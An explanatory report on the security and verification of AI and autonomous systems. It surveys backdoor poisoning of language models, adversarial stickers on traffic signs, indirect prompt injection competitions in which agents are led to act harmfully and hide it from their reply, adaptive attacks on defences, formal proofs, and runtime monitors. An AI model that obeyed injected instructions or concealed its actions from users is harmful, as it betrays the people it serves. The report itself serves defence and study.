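| Connected tools | A web page, email or file that a software agent reads | The agent carries out the attacker's instructions |
| Conventional software | Usually a network connection and an ordinary programming flaw | The attacker alters data or commands, or runs other code |

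### Training data

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning means planting material there so that a model learns something its developers did not intend. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which ordinary testing tends to reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters, so a tester trying them at random will practically never hit a trigger of that kind.

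Researchers used to express the difficulty of poisoning a model as the percentage of its training data an attacker must poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

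The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The backdoored model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for that model.

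Souly and colleagues also studied fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that large models are safer because they train on more clean text, which dilutes the poisoned text. They don't show that anyone can take over a commercial chatbot this way. Producing gibberish is simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

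### Models and their supply chain

Many companies build on a model that somebody else trained. An attacker who publishes such a model, or tampers with one, doesn't need to influence anyone's training data. Backdoors in downloaded models can survive the new owner's fine-tuning and even extra safety training, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

The new owner can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one its publisher announced. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since publication, but not that the publisher was honest. An auditor can check for tampering by reading open-source code, but not by reading a network's weights. Some theoretical work describes backdoors that nobody could detect, although it is unclear whether they are practical.

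### Sensors

Topcu and colleagues point out that an autonomous system needs unmodified signals from its sensors. Jamming drowns out the real signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. The attacker needs equipment that can reach the sensor but doesn't need access to the software. Even if the learned component works perfectly, it may then label an object that isn't there.

A model that combines several kinds of data is not automatically more robust to attack, although using several kinds of sensor should help because an attacker has to fool all of them consistently. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks on a single kind of data that succeeded even though the other kinds were intact, and attacks on several kinds at once.

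### Inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to make them for neural networks. Training uses calculus to find changes to a network's weights that reduce its error, and an attacker can use the same calculus to find changes to a picture that increase the error.

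That calculation requires the network's weights, but attackers often don't need them. They can build a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and try those examples on the real target. This frequently works, apparently because models trained on the same task have similar boundaries between labels.

The altered input can be another player's behaviour rather than a picture. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) mentions a simulated race in which one player learned to fall over in odd ways. Its opponent, which had never seen such behaviour in training, malfunctioned and did not finish.

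Stickers that hide a stop sign from a computer became the field's best-known example. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against the sign recognition in a commercial car, but most experiments used academic models rather than cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. They made each attack with two substitute models and tested it on each car with every sign that car supported, for 30 combinations in all. They ran each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

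The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The papers' results were also a poor guide to which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with the highest original success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, accounted for one of the two successes.

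Part of the explanation seems to be that three of the cars remember a sign until they have driven past it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and a sticker independently succeeds at each with 90% probability, the chance that it succeeds at all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist, because the attack only has to work once. With an independent 10% chance at each of the 20 moments, it has an 88% chance of working at least once.

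Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with this in mind. Some attacks that had scored between 50% and 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Still, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car the attacks fooled was one of those with a memory.

Three runs are also too few to show that an attack rarely works. An attack that fails in all three could still have a success rate as high as 63% by the failure-free formula. The low overall figure is better supported than the result for any single combination, but it applies to attackers who prepared on substitute models. Someone who owned the same car and adjusted the sticker after each attempt might do better.

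### Connected tools

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell them apart. This exposes software agents built on language models to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into an email, web page or file and waits for someone's agent to read it. The attacker needs no access to the agent or its owner's computer. The possible harm depends on what the agent can do, which may include sending email, changing code or spending money.

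Two large competitions have measured how often these attacks work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% when the attacker addressed the model directly.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* It used only indirect injection and set a harder target. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, leave it out of the summary, and report that all is well. Over three weeks, 464 people made about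 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models, scenarios and rules all differed between the competitions, so the lower rates alone are not enough to show that agents improved. The later competition used models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, and most of them ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

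A 0.5% rate might be low for accidental failures in unimportant tasks, but an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, about 600 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success, and sending 600 emails costs almost nothing. Successes in the later competition also came at a steady pace until it ended, so participants had not begun to run out of ideas. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so buying from a different company offers only limited protection.

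Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. This is a fair caution, but "upper bound" is too strong, because the rates average over beginners and experts, the prizes totalled $40,000, and a criminal who expects to make millions could spend far more time on one target.

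Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to limit what an agent can do after it reads text from untrusted sources.

### Conventional software

An autonomous system's learned components depend on an operating system, network connections and libraries of ordinary code. Topcu and colleagues consider security necessary for assured autonomy, and they note that these layers are known to contain vulnerabilities. In 2010, for example, the Car Shark attack took control of a conventional car. Researchers have also found flaws in the image-processing libraries that vision systems use. An attacker could use such a flaw to alter the camera's data before it reaches the neural network, or to run other code on the machine.

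Even a perfect classifier does not protect against an attacker who can change the braking command after the classifier has produced its output. NIST's taxonomy reasonably leaves such attacks to traditional cybersecurity, but an assessor has to cover them as well as the attacks in the taxonomy. In 2020 Shipp and colleagues, from a working group of American defence and intelligence agencies, complained that most research defended only the model and neglected the rest of the process, from data collection to deployment.

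Conventional flaws do have one advantage for the defender, since an engineer can usually find the faulty code, correct it and send the correction to every copy. But attackers can get in through the connection that delivers the correction, so it needs protection too.

### Defences and attackers who adapt

Researchers have proposed many defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They often test a new defence on a fixed collection of known attacks, but people wrote those attacks to beat other systems. A real attacker would study the new defence and look for an attack that beats it.

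In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed inputs, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the scores to propose better ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12.

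One of the 12 defenses repeats the user's request after any text from an outside source, to keep the model focused on it. Another marks trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. The fixed attacks in a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses, but an adaptive search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Something similar had happened with image classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues recount that one team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another later defeated 13 defences. This history is a good reason to give almost no weight to a defence that only its inventors have tested.

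Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. They also tested each defence on its own. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop a careless attacker or add protection when combined with others, but it can't support a claim that attacks will fail.

### Randomized smoothing

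A few defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Formal verification tries to derive the guarantee from the network itself. Randomized smoothing obtains it by adding noise and works with almost any classifier.

To classify a picture, the system makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel value in each one. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the noisy copies, and the system outputs the label with the most votes. Let p₁ be the winning label's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's. No alteration of the original picture smaller than R can change the winner, where

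R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because the votes come from a cloud of pictures around the original. A small alteration moves the cloud slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the votes can change only by a limited amount. In the worst case, an alteration of 0.64 would bring the 90% share down to 50%.

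The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A common picture format has 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, or 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), an attacker who spreads an alteration of size 0.64 evenly changes each value by less than half of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A sticker covering 50 × 50 pixels that changes each value by 0.1 has a size of 8.7, far outside the guarantee.

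More noise does not necessarily help. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but the copies become harder to recognise. If the vote falls to 70–30, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

The guarantee also leaves out several other things:

- It promises that the label will not change, but the label may have been wrong to begin with.
- It does not cover rotating the picture, moving the camera or replacing the sign, unless the total change to the pixels happens to be small.
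- The system can only estimate the true vote shares from a sample of noisy copies, so it has to use cautious estimates, and the guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence.
- It applies to one picture at a time, and some pictures get no useful radius at all.

The method also reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures and takes a great deal of computation, since the classifier has to label many copies of each picture instead of one. Within its limits, though, no attacker can defeat it, because the proof covers every alteration smaller than R, including those nobody has thought of.

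### Publishing vulnerabilities

People who look for vulnerabilities make threat models more realistic. Before Wang and colleagues tested real cars, a carmaker could only guess whether an academic success rate of 51.6% applied to its products. The tests gave one manufacturer two specific weaknesses to fix. Such work also shows which defences should not be relied on, as in Nasr and colleagues' study, and gives developers successful attacks to study so they can repair their systems.

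Publication can also help attackers, and researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Wang and colleagues reported the successful attacks to the car's maker and published a list of five car models without revealing which four they had tested. Souly and colleagues released no code or data. Dziemian and colleagues gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models, and gave the full collection to government institutes in Britain and the United States. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download, and none of which had worked on a closed model.

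Souly and colleagues argue that publicity about poisoning helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to plant the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This is reasonable for poisoning, but it doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the company releases its defence first and the attacker then studies it. A detailed description of a working prompt injection is therefore more useful to the attacker.

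Who can repair the weakness also matters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every customer at once. Each copy of a downloadable model stays as it is until its owner replaces it, so the 95 published attacks may keep working against some copies of Qwen for years.

On the other hand, many attackers don't need research papers. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, with methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In another case described by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers examined 100 phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and found that the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred the images. Keeping the mathematics of adversarial examples secret would not have stopped either group.

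The best compromise is probably to publish straight away that a weakness exists, the conditions under which attacks work and how often they succeed, and to give working attacks privately to whoever can fix the weakness. Prompt injection has no complete fix yet, so those attacks may have to stay private for a long time. Keeping quiet about the weakness itself would be worse, because people would go on giving agents access to their email and bank accounts without knowing that a stranger's message could take control of the agents.

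## Can a learned component be proved safe?

Testers and attackers can try only some of the inputs that a network might receive. A proof shows that, for every input in a stated set, the network's output stays within another stated set. For example, an engineer might prove that a collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. Neural-network verification derives such guarantees from the network's own weights, unlike randomized smoothing.

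### A small proof by hand

Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum and then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two such units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the safety requirement is that y never exceeds 1.2.

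The quickest method is interval arithmetic. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two units sharing their inputs. For h₁ to reach 1, x₂ has to be 0, but for h₂ to reach 1, x₂ has to be 1, so the two can't both reach 1 at once.

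The exact answer comes from splitting the problem into cases according to which units are on (their sum is positive) and which are off. Within each case, the output is a simple formula.

| h₁ | h₂ | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 1, and the network meets the requirement. Interval arithmetic's failure to prove this was not evidence that the network violated the requirement.

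Linear bound propagation is a compromise between the two methods. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. In a large network, a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) does this layer by layer, with lines below each ReLU as well as above it.

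If the bound is still too loose, the verifier branches, splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. Here it might split on whether h₁ is on or off. When h₁ is off, y equals h₂, which interval arithmetic already limits to 1, so only the case where h₁ is on needs a second split. This leaves three cases to check instead of four.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₂ into k equal slices lowers the interval bound to 1 + 1/k, so five slices prove the requirement. This works well with few inputs, but a small photograph has 150,528 pixel values, and halving the range of each would produce 2^150,528 boxes, a number with more than 45,000 digits. For image networks, verifiers usually split on units instead.

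With n units there can be 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In practice, good bounds often settle most of the cases at once.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong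 turns to either side.

Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice on an input between those tested. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so 300 units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, too many to check. The Reluplex solver instead searched for an input that would break a requirement. It let trial values violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repaired them one at a time, and split a unit into its two cases only when repairs kept failing. After it had split about a tenth of the units, bounds on the values often determined the states of all the rest.

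One requirement was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an aircraft directly ahead.

In one network, it found an input for which the advice conflicted with the original table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the developers decided that this was acceptable because the networks had a bias towards repeating their previous advice. So the requirement was wrong, even though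 experts had written it for a system with only five inputs. The proofs also cover only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard exercise. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users of commercial engineering software how to run the checks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three of the 13 competing programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of them.

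In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, each with either a proof or a counterexample. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
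| Indoor objects seen by a robot | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The photograph network is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every requirement for it. A small enough change to a picture leaves most units fixed on or off, so few need their on and off cases checked separately, and some of the 18 questions involved changing only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more kinds of curved function than ReLU networks, and straight lines fit these functions less tightly.

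Another competitor, ACT, which finished tenth, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer questions, and nobody produced a counterexample. This is weak evidence that its proofs are sound, because the people who built the benchmark had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

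False proofs are a general problem. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN did so once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a proof can fail when the margin is very small. Ladner and colleagues hope every verifier will eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

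Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network correctly labelled 83.5% of a set of small test pictures, and for 66% of the set its label provably stayed correct when each colour value could shift by up to 2 of its 255 steps. With shifts of up to 8 steps, a similar network labelled 57% correctly and had provably stable, correct labels for 35%, so neither would be much use for driving.

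For language models, the results are still modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the next word from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers that represent the text shift very slightly. Its bounds needed a safety multiplier to be reliable, and because that multiplier was chosen by experiment, the result falls short of a proof. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the false results in 450 checks of GPT-2 and a smaller model, but it also reduced the share of GPT-2 samples that passed from 54% to 40%.

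### Proofs about a whole control loop

A system can be safe even if its neural network is wrong about every picture. TaxiNet is an experimental network that uses a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple controller steers by these estimates. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. If the network always placed the aircraft one metre too far left, the controller would steer it to one metre right of the line and keep it there, which would meet the requirement.

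The reverse can also happen when small errors, each harmless alone, push the aircraft in the same direction one after another. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that robustness to changes in individual images does not show what will happen over many steps. A proof of what happens over many steps has to cover the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft.

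*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) attempts this for a Cessna taxiing at five metres per second. Let p be its distance from the centreline and θ its heading error. The steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Two more equations give the next position and heading. The camera is harder to model because no equation gives the picture it will take from a given position. The researchers trained a second network to draw the runway from any position and heading, with two extra inputs to vary the scene. They then connected it to the controller's network, forming a single network that takes four numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels.

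They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles the combined network could produce, and the equations of motion then gave all the cells the aircraft could enter next. This let them show that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and that network learned from a flight simulator. If it never generates glare on a wet runway, the proof does not apply to glare. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), another study of TaxiNet, also treats modelling the camera and the network as the main challenge. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) avoids a learned image generator by calculating how a runway looks to a landing aircraft from the geometry of the camera. This suits a runway, which is flat and has a known shape, but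 it would be much harder to apply to a street full of people.

Control loops without a camera are easier to verify. The drone in the table has a controller that receives measurements, and two programs settled all 80 questions about whether an energy-like quantity keeps falling, as it must if the drone is to return to steady flight. However, these checks used a small trained network in place of the drone's actual physics. Verifying a car that brakes according to what its camera sees was still an open problem in September 2026, according to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

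### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles. Nobody has a similar definition for "there is a pedestrian in this picture". A pedestrian can be near or far, wear a dark coat, stand half hidden by a van or push a bicycle, and no known set of inequalities over pixel values includes all these pictures and excludes lamp posts. If someone wrote a definition that a computer could check, it would itself be a pedestrian detector, and the car would not need a learned one.

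Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2025) divide a proof about such a system into three parts. For a car that must stop for pedestrians, they would be roughly as follows:

1. The environment proof shows that the car stops in time if its detector reports every pedestrian within, say, 50 metres.
2. The embedding proof shows that every such pedestrian produces a picture in some precisely defined set.
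3. The network proof shows that the network outputs "pedestrian" for every picture in that set.

The slides list the method for the embedding proof as "???". The environment proof is not easy either. It needs a precise statement of what the car should do, and traffic rules are hard to formalise, as Sifakis (2018) observes in *Autonomous Systems*.

Researchers mostly avoid the problem by taking a picture that a person has labelled and proving that the network's label stays the same under any small enough change. For the indoor robot listed in the table, such a change might amount to the camera moving about a hundredth of a millimetre either way. Covering one metre of movement would take some 50,000 such proofs placed end to end, and they would apply to only one object in one light.

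Proving that a label is stable also doesn't prove that it is correct. Uber's software in Tempe never labelled the woman a pedestrian. If it had labelled her a vehicle, a stability proof would have shown only that small changes to the sensor data would not change that wrong label.

Some benchmarks are meant to get closer to meaning. One of them, safeNLP, uses small networks that check sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its developers turned each sentence and many automatically reworded versions of it into lists of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box containing them all. The network must give the right answer everywhere in the box. The best programs proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. The idea is sensible, but a new rewording can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

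Counterexamples can be more useful than proofs. In the traffic-sign benchmark, verifiers proved nothing, but they found 36 cases in which a limited change to the pixels changed the network's label. An engineer can study those pictures and retrain the network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to rely much more on proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed that a powerful AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world it acts on, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a disaster.

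Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. One objection is that a proof is only as good as its model of the world, and nobody has an accurate model of a city, let alone of human society. Another is that "harm" must be even harder to define than "pedestrian". A third is that it is difficult to prove anything even about GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

Supporters have a good answer to the objection that large models are too big to verify. If the large model's job is to design something simpler, such as a controller or a program, together with a proof, the verifier does not have to examine the model, however opaque it is. A related approach is to check each proposed action with a simple monitor, which may itself be provably correct.

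They reply that the world model doesn't have to be accurate if it is cautious enough to allow for everything that might plausibly happen. Engineers already rely on imperfect models to certify bridges. This approach is reasonable where the range of possibilities is well known. Where it isn't, the model may allow for too little and give a false guarantee, or allow for so much that it rules out nearly every action.

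Supporters also suggest starting with narrow engineering problems. Electricity grids are a promising example because the physics of circuits already supplies the model, and the limits on voltages and power lines supply the specification. Neither exists for a chatbot that advises millions of people. In one competition benchmark on neural networks that predict how to run a grid, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 questions. This is still some way from certifying a real grid, because the changes in demand it considered did not exactly follow physical laws.

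### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs that a program such as Lean checks line by line. Formal proof therefore takes much less human work, and nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any faulty step. AI-written proofs should help most with the conventional parts of an autonomous system, such as the braking logic and the environment proof.

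AI can also write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build one called Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came a close second in the competition and gave no wrong answers.

Networks themselves are hard to handle in proof assistants like Lean. Daggitt (2026), who works on verification languages, warns that writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash it, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. Mathematicians keep proofs short by finding structure and proving useful intermediate results. A trained network has no parts with an obvious meaning for such results to describe, so much of a proof about it tends to be calculation and case-splitting. Better mathematics may reduce that work, but the NP-completeness result suggests that some cases will stay hard.

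None of this supplies the missing specification. When an AI proves a famous conjecture, mathematicians have already agreed on what the conjecture means. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people wanted. The developers of ACAS Xu discovered that one of their requirements was wrong only by investigating why the networks had violated it.

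An AI system could propose an exact definition of "pedestrian", perhaps in the form of another, larger network. A verifier could then try to prove that the car's network matches this definition on every picture. Such a proof would not show that the definition itself is correct, so people would still have to test it on pictures.

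## Can a simple monitor make an untrusted component safe to use?

Nobody can yet prove that a car's neural network recognises every pedestrian, but engineers can prove that a simple braking controller stops the car within a certain distance. If the simple controller takes over whenever the network is about to cause a crash, the car may be safe even with an unsafe network. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

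### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program reorder the items in a list but not add, delete or change them, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

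A vehicle's controller is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is the correct one. Sha's solution is to accept any command that leaves the vehicle in a state from which a simple controller could still recover. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to neural networks, describes three parts:

1. A capable but unverified controller normally drives the vehicle.
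2. A simple, verified controller handles dangerous situations.
3. A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

The monitor has to switch to a backup controller while recovery is still possible. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car moving at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away, which hasn't crashed yet but which no controller can stop in time.

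Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a stationary lorry. Its brakes respond after 0.5 seconds and then slow it by 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The monitor must therefore brake while the lorry is at least 26.25 metres away. In practice it needs a margin, because the car travels 1.5 metres between checks if the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, and the distance measurement may be wrong.

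The calculation also depends on the road. On a wet surface where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the car needs 45 metres to stop. A monitor still set for 6 m/s² would start braking at 26.25 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at 10.6 metres per second. A monitor always set for a wet road would prevent both crashes, but on a dry road it would take over almost 19 metres too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce such early takeovers in mobile robots by keeping several backup controllers and working out the safe region for the current context. Their design kept a robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and also protected one whose main controller had learned by imitation.

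Designers must also decide when the monitor should return control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as the car is barely safe, the learned controller may speed up again, and the car will lurch as control switches back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which the backup keeps control until the vehicle meets a release condition, such as having stopped. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup must end in a manoeuvre it can sustain, such as circling at a safe height.

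According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller will run in time and work despite those faults. They don't have to verify the complex controller at all. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the proof therefore gets no harder as the complex controller grows, and engineers needn't repeat it after an update. Road testing lacks this advantage, because after each new release it is unclear how far the old record still applies.

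Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software has a backup based on control laws from the 747. Those laws had been in use for over 25 years, so engineers understood them well. The newer software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

### Fighter aircraft

The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

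Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that pulled up needlessly during low-level flying would annoy pilots and could endanger them. Pilots can also override the system.

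Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 and 12. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. In tests that ended in 2010, it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the failure-free formula, this shows with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one in about 560 recoveries.

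The US Air Force has since put learned controllers under a monitor of this kind. Its X-62A is a modified F-16 that has flown with AI since late 2022. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, "safety trips" monitor over 200 limits on this aircraft. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The trips date from the late 1990s, and the test pilots did not change them when the AI was added.

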